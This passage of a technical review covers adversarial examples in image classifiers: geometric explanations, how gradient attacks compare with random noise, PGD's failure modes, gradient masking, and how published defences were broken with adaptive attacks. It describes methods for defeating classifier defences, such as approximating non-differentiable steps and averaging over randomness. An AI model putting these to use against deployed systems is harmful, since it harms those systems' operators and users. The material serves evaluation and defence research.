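The results so far depend on how the classifier is built. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) look for an explanation in the data instead, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first known as *Adversarial Spheres*). Their inputs are random points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the model has to predict which sphere a point is on.

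"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lay on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. PGD still found errors when each altered point was projected back onto its own sphere, which kept the correct answer from changing. The mean L2 distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

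A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and so near. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one half and less than 1, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies (2.33 for 99%). The errors are farthest from the other points when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the sphere's surface starts 0.98 above the plane of the equator. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, and the 1% cap has to start at a height of about 0.10. No arrangement of the errors can keep them farther away. To double the average distance, a model would have to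 reduce its error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

Three different networks, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, came close to this limit. On this dataset, the small perturbations follow from the ordinary error rate, so the only defence is to make fewer errors. With unlimited training data, one of the three networks, which squares its hidden values, learned to separate the spheres perfectly and so had no adversarial examples. Below 100 dimensions, PGD also found no errors in the ReLU network, though it may have missed some.

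The explanation applies poorly to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. The errors of an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% were at an average distance of 1.3, about five times nearer than the geometry of the digits required, so most of the vulnerability must come from the network.

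### Stable under noise and vulnerable to gradients

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ask how a classifier can withstand large random changes but fail under small chosen ones. Their simplest model has two classes, each filling a ball of radius 1. The centres are a short distance 2g apart, so the balls overlap almost entirely. The classifier is the flat boundary halfway between the centres.

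In high dimension this crude classifier is very accurate, because nearly all of a ball's points lie close to the plane through its centre that runs parallel to the boundary. Suppose g is 0.05, there are 10,000 dimensions, and the points are spread evenly through the balls. Their formulas then give an error rate below two in a million. A perturbation of length 0.1 can push all but that same share of points across the boundary. But a random perturbation of at most that length has at most about a one in 30,000 chance of causing an error.

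A typical point lies about 0.05 from the boundary. A perturbation of length 0.1 that points straight at the boundary crosses it, while a random one of the same length typically moves the point only 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001 towards or away from it. In this model the gradient gives the direction straight to the boundary exactly, so here too the search finds the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues prove similar results for curved boundaries and a wide range of distributions. In their tests on CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as a successful attack also failed to change most answers.

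The gap between the classes hides the problem from tests with random noise. In a simulation of two half-balls that touched, random perturbations caused errors at a noticeable rate that changed little with dimension. A small gap removes nearly all of these errors but hardly hinders an attacker who knows the gradient. The guarantee against noise, however, assumes a fixed L2 length. With a fixed L∞ budget, the L2 length of a random perturbation grows as √d, and the chance of an error need not fall to zero.

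### Is dimension the cause?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that vulnerability does not follow from high dimension. Adding pixels to an image increases the shift in score caused by a perturbation aligned with the weights, but it also increases the score that the shift has to overcome. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, both grow in proportion to the dimension d, so their ratio stays constant.

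They tested this with a linear support vector machine that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, once at 28 by 28 pixels and once at 200 by 200, filling in the extra pixels by interpolation and adding a little noise. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both amount to a typical change of 0.16 per pixel. If vulnerability had grown with √d, the change per pixel would have fallen by a factor of seven at the larger size.

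The disagreement is about whether the score grows as fast as the aligned shift as the dimension d increases. With weights of size 1/√d, the aligned shift grows as √d. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the contributions to the score mostly cancel and its size stays constant. If the weights follow a pattern that is present in the image, the contributions add up and the score also grows as √d. The random-network theorems describe the first case. Tanay and Griffin's digit classifier was closer to the second, since its weights looked much like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7.

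They also constructed a classification problem with 10,000-pixel images and no adversarial examples. Both classes have random noise in the left half of the image, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. The point on its boundary nearest to any of these images has a mid-grey right half, and people would also place that image between the classes.

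Their own explanation is based on the angle of the boundary. Images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a boundary can tilt along a direction with little variation without changing how real images are classified. Suppose that one class lies at a = 1 and the other at a = −1, and that a second value b is always zero. The rules "a > 0" and "a + 10b > 0" classify these data identically, but each input is at a distance of 1 from the first boundary and about 0.1 from the second.

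To see when training produces such a tilt, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise. A classifier regularised with a penalty on large weights misclassified some of the noise images and stayed almost untilted. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image, tilted by 97% of a right angle, and became vulnerable to barely perceptible perturbations. The number of pixels was the same in both cases. In a similar case from the MNIST analysis by Gilmer and colleagues, a flat boundary placed across a direction of low variation cut off only 0.01% of the digits, yet the average digit was just 0.084 away from it.

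This is a strong objection to the claim that high dimension alone makes networks vulnerable, but a weaker one to the claim that it contributes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also enlarged images without adding detail, and their networks did become more vulnerable. Regularisation is the most likely reason the outcomes differed. The digit classifier was regularised enough to keep its weights smooth across neighbouring pixels, and the convolutional networks' vulnerability likewise depended less on dimension as PGD training grew stronger. Extra pixels create directions in which images barely vary, and training determines how sharply the model's output changes along them. Tanay and Griffin acknowledged that they didn't know how to regularise deep networks effectively, since a penalty on weights prevents tilting only when it acts directly on pixel values.

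In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changed d but kept the content the same. Across several architectures, including some designed for robustness, the distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. The extra distortion needed to obtain one particular wrong label was small and also fell as resolution rose.

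The same study casts doubt on the usual geometric explanation. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues applies to any classifier, under the condition that it assigns less than half of the space of possible images to the class in question. The chance that an image of that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example is then at least

1 − U·e^(−πdγ) / (2π√(dγ)),

where γ is the mean squared change per value and U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere. If a class spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1. A typical change of 1% of the brightness range would then give a chance of at least 56% at 784 values and near certainty at 150,528. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the region occupied by a real class shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. U then grows exponentially, and the formula may guarantee nothing. Adversarial examples became easier to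 find even though the theorem's main assumption failed, and the study leaves open whether the data or the architecture is responsible.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measures the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set varies in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while the natural images of a class vary in about 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to any given image, so a short step should reach it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, and images lay farther from their sets.

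This fits Tanay and Griffin's view that the number of pixels matters less than how the model divides the space between real images. But it is limited evidence about causes because of how the team sampled the sets. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network was 90% confident. If that takes only a short step, the samples keep nearly all the variation of the original noise. The high dimension may then be a result of the boundary being near, rather than the cause.

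## How gradient-built perturbations compare with random ones

For many images, some small perturbation causes the model to make an error, but random noise of similar size almost never does. Researchers can measure how rare such errors are by how large random noise must be to change the model's answer, or by what share of random perturbations of a fixed size change it.

### How far noise has to go

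Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest L2 changes that three kinds of search can find. A search free to use every direction finds the nearest error, at distance r. A purely random search can only move back and forth along one random line. Between the two is a "semi-random" search, which can combine m random directions in the best way. For a flat boundary, they proved that the semi-random search typically needs a perturbation of length

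√(d/m) · r.

When m = 1, this factor is √d. When m is 1% of d, the perturbation is only ten times as long as the distance to the nearest error, which may still be too small to see.

The theorem also covers boundaries that curve very slightly. For a single random line and a photograph with 150,528 values, the radius of curvature must be at least about 750,000 times r. Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices of real decision boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes meet. Rough curvature estimates from these slices satisfied the condition when m was, for example, a thousandth of d. But the theorem depends on how the whole boundary curves, which a few slices do not capture.

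Their experiments are therefore the better evidence. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they reduced the number of directions, m, from d/4 to d/100, which raised the predicted length from 2 times the minimum distortion to 10 times. The measured lengths were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. On MNIST, d/100 is about eight directions, which is close to pure noise, though the results there varied widely from image to image. They used a search similar to DeepFool to find both the measured lengths and the minimum distortion, so an overestimate common to both would cancel in the ratio. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derived similar bounds for noise under other norms and found that they predicted the behaviour of deep image classifiers well.

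### From an error rate to a distance

The same geometry works in reverse: the error rate under noise indicates how near the closest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a flat boundary and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normally distributed number, also with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, the boundary is at a distance of

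r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1 and the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the nearest error is 0.233 away from the original image. The length of the noise is about σ√d, where d is the number of values in the image. In three dimensions this is 0.17, less than the distance to the error. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.5, and for a photograph with 150,528 values it is 38.8, about 167 times the distance to the nearest error. A modest error rate under heavy noise therefore implies an error very close to the original image.

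Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. PGD can only overestimate the minimum distortion, so the nearest errors may be closer than the formula predicts. The formula also applies to each boundary separately. For one ImageNet photo of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle", which implies a boundary at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found a "miniature poodle" error at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong label, PGD found an "indri" error at 0.024.

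Part of the result holds for every possible model, but only for noisy copies, not originals. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normal distributions, implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error whenever the error rate μ is below one half. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible, and the five networks in the study were close to that limit. The errors can lie much farther away only if there are fewer of them, as with Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres.

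Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and mistakes under noise are two signs of the same problem. Several published defences that only made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples did not improve performance under noise either, so noise is an easy way to test a defence. Ford and colleagues also report an exception in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which PGD training made more resistant to small perturbations but no better under noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

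### Random draws of the same size

Random noise is much less likely to cause an error when it is as short as the attack. With a flat boundary, noise ten times as long as the minimum distortion causes an error with probability Φ(−√d/10), where d is the number of values in the image and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. That is about 1.5 in 100 million for a CIFAR-10 image and less than one in 10³⁰⁰ for a photograph with 150,528 values.

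Real networks fail under random noise more often than a flat boundary would predict. Sutton and colleagues found adversarial examples for 94.2% of ImageNet images on ResNet-50, a standard network. They gave each of these images 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times the length of the successful attack, and the network misclassified 2.5% of the images at least once. On two-class problems made from CIFAR-10, the figure was 41% for a typical problem. One possible reason is that their attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error. If the nearest error on a CIFAR-10 image were a sixteenth of the noise's length away instead of a tenth, a flat boundary would give about an even chance of at least one error in 2,000 draws. For overestimation alone to explain the ImageNet failures, the attack would have to be more than ten times as long as the distance to the nearest error, so curved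 boundaries probably contribute.

In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) applied up to 700,000 random perturbations to each correctly classified image at a fixed L∞ budget, and counted the image as misclassified if any of them changed the model's answer. At small budgets on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, random perturbations still caused misclassification in far fewer images than the fast gradient sign method or PGD did. Results were comparable only at large budgets. If none of the 700,000 perturbations changes an image's classification, the probability that a random perturbation would do so is below about four in a million, with 95% confidence.

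A perturbation can be rare without being the worst, however. For a linear score on a CIFAR-10 image, fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁰ random perturbations of a given L2 length lower the score by at least half as much as the best one of that length. An attack could therefore beat any feasible number of random draws and still lower the score by only half as much as possible.

### The directional risk

An attack's result may be one point in a broad region of errors or an isolated exception. To tell these apart, Rossolini mixes the attack's perturbation with noise. Let v be the direction of the perturbation, scaled to L2 length 1, and let z be noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every value. The directional risk is the probability that the model misclassifies x + η, where

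η = κv + z, rescaled to the size of the attack's perturbation.

The concentration κ sets how strongly the noise is biased towards the attack direction v. At κ = 0 the perturbation η is pure noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. The noise has a length of about √d, so the share of η's length that points along v is roughly κ/√(d + κ²). Rossolini proposes κ = d^(1/4) as a convenient reference value, not an optimal one. For his ImageNet images this is about 20, which puts only 5% of the length along v. He supports the choice by showing that the ranking of images by risk at this value still resembles their ranking under pure noise, though the resemblance is already fading.

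He also designed an attack, the directional noisy attack, to score well on this measure. At each step, it averages the gradient over ten points scattered around the current direction, so it tends to find directions whose neighbours also raise the loss. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The momentum method in the table takes repeated gradient steps and adds part of the earlier steps to each new one.

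| Attack | Images misclassified | Average risk at the reference κ | κ at which average risk reaches 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 92.9% | 0.094 | 52 |
| Momentum method | 99.9% | 0.079 | 54 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 0.026 | 153 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100.0% | 0.015 | 244 |
| Directional noisy attack | 99.0% | 0.106 | 41 |

Twenty-step PGD succeeds on virtually every image, but its perturbations are the least tolerant of noise. About half of the perturbation's length must point along the PGD direction to reach an average risk of 0.25, compared with 13% for the one-step method. PGD also performed worst at this budget on the three other ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer. The directional noisy attack performed best, as expected, since Rossolini built it for this measure, but even its average risk is only about 0.1 at the reference value.

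### Why a stronger search finds narrower failures

Rossolini concludes that PGD exploits extremely narrow ranges of directions. This can happen because PGD's objective is to raise the loss at a single point, regardless of whether the neighbouring points are also errors.

The one-step method uses only the slopes at the original image. When its perturbation succeeds, those slopes have usually stayed fairly accurate over the whole distance, so a diluted version of the perturbation still pushes the score in the right direction. PGD recomputes the slopes at each step and can exploit ones that exist only near its current position. Its final perturbation may then have little to do with the slopes at the original image, or even point against them, as Mądry and colleagues saw. If noise replaces most of such a perturbation, the image never reaches the region where the later slopes applied.

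A strong search need not end this way, since the momentum method fooled the network on almost as many images as 20-step PGD, with five times the average risk. Step size may account for part of the difference. Rossolini's PGD moved each value by 2/255 at a time, half the budget, while the momentum method used steps of a tenth of the budget. Large steps can make values jump back and forth across their permitted range, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the search's strength from the effect of its settings.

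The choice of norm also affects the comparison. Under L∞, the random noise is rescaled until its largest absolute value equals the budget. Among 150,528 normally distributed values, the largest is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero, so most of the others change by much less than the budget allows. The one-step method changes nearly every value by the full amount. The L2 results avoid this mismatch and show a smaller gap. With an L2 budget of 1.0, the average risk was 0.053 for 20-step PGD and 0.117 for the one-step method.

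### Everyday reliability and deliberate search

Rossolini recommends that safety tests measure directional risk as well as an attack's success rate. A camera's noise does not follow the gradient, so the success rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary disturbances of the same size will cause mistakes. The images most at risk at low κ were mainly those on which the model had low confidence, so confidence may help to predict failures under noise. It is a poor guide to failures under attack, because strong attacks also succeed on confident answers.

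*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained models, shows that a network can resist random noise and still fail under attack. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network kept 97.6% of its correct answers under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per value, but none under the paper's strongest attacks. Training on random noise raised the share kept under noise to 99.1% but left the share kept under attack at zero. Training on PGD attacks raised the two shares to 99.6% and 46.3%, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that resistance to noise comes "for free" with training against attacks.

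The noise figures overstate the benefit of PGD training because they include only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. PGD training lowered that share from 94.9% to 83.8%. If every mistake on a clean image also counts as a mistake under noise, the ordinary network is more accurate at a noise level of 0.03 (92.6% versus 83.5%), but the PGD-trained network is more accurate at 0.12 (79.5% versus 44.6%).

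Successful perturbations are rare among random ones, but an attacker who has the gradient can compute one in a few steps. Sutton and colleagues therefore call it dangerous for a critical system to be stable under noise but unstable under attack. How often real attackers have access to the gradient is a separate question.

Ford and colleagues claim that errors from attacks and errors from random noise are one phenomenon, and Rossolini finds that attacks are unrepresentative of noise. These findings can both hold because Ford and colleagues compare small attacks with noise many times larger, while Rossolini keeps the sizes equal. When the decision boundary is nearly flat, the larger noise crosses it often enough to cause a noticeable error rate, but noise as small as the attack almost never reaches it.

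### Between the average and the worst case

Someone who cares about rare failures, but not about failures with a probability of one in 10³⁰⁰, needs a measure between the average over noise and the maximum. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose

(average of L(x + δ, y)^q)^(1/q),

where the average is over random perturbations δ. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average loss, and as q grows it approaches the highest loss. Suppose the loss is 5 on one perturbation in a million and 0.1 on all the others. The measure is then 0.10 at q = 1, 1.26 at q = 10 and 4.4 at q = 100.

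Simple sampling cannot estimate this for large q, because 2,000 draws have only a 0.2% chance of including the one-in-a-million case. Rice and colleagues instead sample perturbations in proportion to a power of their loss, gradually raising that power from 0 to q and using the gradient to guide the sampling towards high loss. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with an L∞ budget of 0.3, the estimate at q = 1,000 was 0.27 with simple sampling and 4.46 with their method. PGD reached an average loss of 11.65, so even the higher estimate was far below the worst case.

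The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. On CIFAR-10, the average loss under noise was 0.45 for an ordinary network and 0.73 for a PGD-trained one. At q = 10, which gives modestly more weight to bad perturbations, the ordinary network's value rose to 0.84 while the PGD-trained network's hardly changed, so the ranking reversed.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) requires a model to be right on all but a share ρ of the perturbations. Its theorems show that, for some classes of problem, even a tiny ρ removes most of the drawbacks of full robustness, so the model needs no more training data than in ordinary learning and loses almost no accuracy. Zhang and colleagues applied the same criterion to their CIFAR-10 networks. With ρ at 1% and noise of up to 0.03, the ordinary network met it on 89.8% of the images it had classified correctly.

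Olivier and Raj's *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (2022) measures how hard it is to find a successful perturbation when its direction is restricted, much as in the semi-random search of Fawzi and colleagues. This measure, "adversarial sparsity", shows that some defences broken by strong attacks had no effect, while others had made successful perturbations rarer. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) can also make them rarer by itself, even when robust accuracy does not change.

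## Why following the gradient can miss the worst perturbation

In a trained network, the input gradient is reliable only near the current point. A search that follows it can therefore raise the loss at every step and still end at an input the model gets right, even though the model makes an error on another input within the perturbation budget.

### A one-dimensional example

Take a model with a single input, and let the perturbation δ be anything from −1 to 1. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, so the answer is wrong when the margin is below zero. In this model it is

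m(δ) = 0.3 − 0.2δ − 2·max(0, −δ − 0.5).

The last term comes from a ReLU unit, whose output is zero unless δ is below −0.5. At the original input, where δ = 0, the margin is 0.3 and its slope is −0.2, so an attacker following the gradient raises δ to lower the margin. The slope stays the same up to the limit, so the search ends at δ = 1, where the margin is 0.1 and the answer is still correct.

In the other direction, the margin first rises to 0.4 at δ = −0.5. The ReLU unit switches on there, and the margin then falls nine times as steeply as it rose. It crosses zero at δ = −0.72 and reaches −0.5 at δ = −1, which is the worst case. Taking smaller steps or more steps would not help a search that starts from the original input, because the unit is off there and adds nothing to the gradient.

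A random start works if it lands below −0.5, which happens one time in four, so ten restarts have a 94% chance of finding the error. The chance is much lower when an error depends on several inputs at once. Suppose the margin is the sum of ten such terms, one per input, plus 4.7. It is −0.3 when all ten perturbations are −1, but 0.3 when one of them is 1. A search with small steps then succeeds only if all ten inputs start below −0.5. That happens about once in a million starts, so the search needs about 727,000 restarts for a 50% chance of success.

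### An "eight" that PGD could not change

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They trained a medium-sized convolutional network on MNIST to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, then attacked a handwritten "eight" with an L∞ budget of 0.1, running 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starts. The network still classified the most damaging result as an "eight". However, an exact solver, which treats each ReLU unit as a switch and can work through the combinations, found a perturbation within the same budget that caused the network to classify the image as a "two".

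The caption describes both pictures as worst-case perturbations, although only the one found by the solver is. The appendix labels them more precisely as "worst attack found using PGD" and "actual worst attack".

Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on the plane that contains the original image and both perturbations. Over much of this plane, the slopes led towards PGD's solution and away from the solver's, as in the one-dimensional example. The errors also lay in a corner of the permitted region. Gowal and colleagues argue that a search with a fixed step size overshoots such a corner and bounces between the edges unless its steps become small enough. The plot supports the explanation about slopes more directly, because it shows the loss but not the path that PGD took. A single image can't show how common such failures are.

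### Searches that go round in circles

Bouncing is common. Suppose the loss is highest when one value has moved by 0.9 of the budget, and the step size is a quarter of the budget. From the limit, PGD steps back to 0.75, where the slope has the opposite sign, so the next step returns to the limit. The search alternates between these two positions and never gets closer to the peak than a tenth of the budget. With a fixed step size and no momentum, each move depends only on the current position, so a run that returns to an earlier perturbation repeats the same steps forever.

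In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) looked for such repeats in attacks on 12 networks trained to be robust. They allowed 1,000 steps per image, as evaluation guides have long recommended. On four of the five ImageNet models, stopping at the first repeat saved about 90% of all steps and did not change the measured robust accuracy. On one of these models, the attack reached a repeat within 82 steps for half of the images that resisted it. Attacks on two of the other models hardly ever repeated.

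An attack that runs for a thousand steps can therefore explore no more than a much shorter one. Successful attacks usually needed only two or three steps. When Doldo and colleagues used the saved steps to restart from new random points, robust accuracy on seven CIFAR models fell by at most a third of a percentage point. Either few errors remained, or random restarts were as bad at finding them as in the ten-input example.

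Changing the step size during the run prevents exact cycles but does not always make the attack stronger. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size and uses momentum, reduced one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 70.1%, while fixed-step PGD reduced it to 59.1%. On another model, Auto-PGD did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 58.4%, compared with 59.6% for fixed-step PGD. Testing the first model only with Auto-PGD would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 11 points.

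### Gradient masking

In these examples the gradient is correct but only describes the immediate neighbourhood. Gradient masking makes the gradient itself useless for search without removing the errors. Goodfellow illustrates it with a staircase function that rounds every pixel before the network receives it:

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255,

where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. The staircase is flat between its jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. By the chain rule, every slope behind it is multiplied by zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. But the values in an ordinary 8-bit image already lie on the steps, so the rounding does not change them. Every 8-bit adversarial example that fooled the original network also fools the new one. The network appears to have become robust, but for 8-bit images its true robust accuracy is the same as before.

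Masking can also happen by accident. The outputs of some units flatten out at high and low inputs, and their slopes can become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Goodfellow also counts gradients that are very noisy or point the wrong way as masking.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the resulting gap a model's "obscurity" to an attack. Expressed as accuracy, it is

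obscurity = accuracy under the attack − true robust accuracy.

Researchers usually cannot compute the true value, so they cannot compute the obscurity exactly. But a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, and in 2018 two teams showed how large the obscurity could be for published defences.

### The defences of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without proof, robustness against an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

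Some defences contained a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran the real model on the forward pass, but on the backward pass they replaced that step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the step only cleans up the image and returns nearly the same picture, the replacement can be a function that returns its input unchanged. The gradients are then slightly wrong, but following them over many iterations still produces images that the model misclassifies. Using the replacement on the forward pass as well made the attack far weaker or stopped it from working.

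Other defences changed the image or the network at random each time, so a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Attackers solved this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A few defences put the image through a long optimisation loop before classifying it, and the gradient vanished or exploded on the way back through it. Attackers either replaced the loop on the backward pass or searched only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

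Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with training on adversarial examples, it seemed to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% of a network trained with PGD alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

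Uesato and colleagues did not use the model's gradient in some of their attacks. Their search, called SPSA, randomly moves each value of the current image up or down by the same amount, then makes the opposite change to the current image, and compares the loss at the two points. It averages many such comparisons to choose the direction of the next step. SPSA needs only the model's outputs, but it is orders of magnitude less efficient than using gradients.

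| Defence | Dataset and L∞ budget | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 0.008 | 15% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
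| PixelDefend, a clean-up loop | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 75% | about 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 0.008 | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |

Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with an approximate gradient and reduced its accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues reached with a gradient-free search. Both figures are upper bounds on the defence's accuracy against the worst perturbation. Uesato and colleagues warn that, because the defence is so slow to run, a search using more computation might find further errors.

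The denoiser, which had won a competition on adversarial defences, is an ordinary differentiable network placed in front of the classifier, and it did not mask its gradient. The earlier test had attacked the classifier alone and then passed the resulting images through the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the two networks together, accuracy fell from 75% to zero.

Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make a researcher suspect masking:

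- A single gradient step does more damage than many steps.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.
- The attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget.

None of these should happen if the search works well. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so the search should always succeed. But the absence of these signs doesn't prove that a search is good. In the ten-input example, gradient search would fail, and so would random sampling, because hardly any random points are errors.

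### A network that withstood both kinds of search

Uesato and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' PGD method. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD, a gradient attack, and 51% under SPSA, which is gradient-free. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. They regard this as evidence, though "far from conclusive", that PGD is close to the best attack on differentiable image classifiers.

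The result makes masking unlikely in that network, because a masked gradient would not have stopped SPSA. It is weaker evidence that PGD found the worst case, because SPSA also relies on points near its current position and can be misled in the same way. The two searches can therefore agree even when both are wrong. In the one-dimensional example, comparing the margins at two points on either side of the original input gives the wrong direction unless both points are more than 0.625 away from it.

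### Attacks adapted to each defence

After 2018, researchers increasingly tested new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of papers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Carlini and colleagues had written in 2019 that most papers proposing defences were soon shown to be wrong, and defences continued to fail after adaptive testing became common. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them, though accuracy did not always fall to zero. Most gave no more protection than an undefended or conventionally defended baseline.

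Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and each stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss. Choosing that loss was often the hard part. Several of the original papers used a loss that measured success poorly, so even maximising it perfectly could have produced a correctly classified image. Others reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy worked against all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

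This leaves the problem of telling a strong defence from a weak attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose testing the attack on a problem that is known to have a solution. For each image, their test

1. samples some points well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit;
2. keeps the network as it is except for the last layer, and trains a new last layer to separate the two groups;
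3. checks that the separation is perfect, so that every point at the limit counts as an adversarial example for the original image; and
4. runs the original paper's attack on the modified network.

A random search with about the same number of tries shows how hard the test is. If the attack misses errors that certainly exist, its failure on the original network is only weak evidence that the network is robust.

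The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Later work had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Passing the test does not show that an attack is strong enough, since the real network's errors may be harder to find than the artificial ones.

By 2025, PGD was still one of the most widely used attacks, often as part of a standard ensemble such as AutoAttack. Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD came within one percentage point of the ensemble's result on all but one of the ImageNet models, within three points on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100. Most of these models were adversarially trained, and standard attacks work comparatively well on such models. If Tramèr and colleagues are right that every unusual defence needs its own attack, a fixed ensemble is least reliable against new defences.

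### Errors planted out of reach

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to make their errors as hard as possible for a strong gradient search to find. They wanted to test verifiers, the programs that try to prove a network robust. In a 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou had reported proofs for every problem in one set. The proofs later turned out to be invalid, but at the time nobody could produce an error to refute them.

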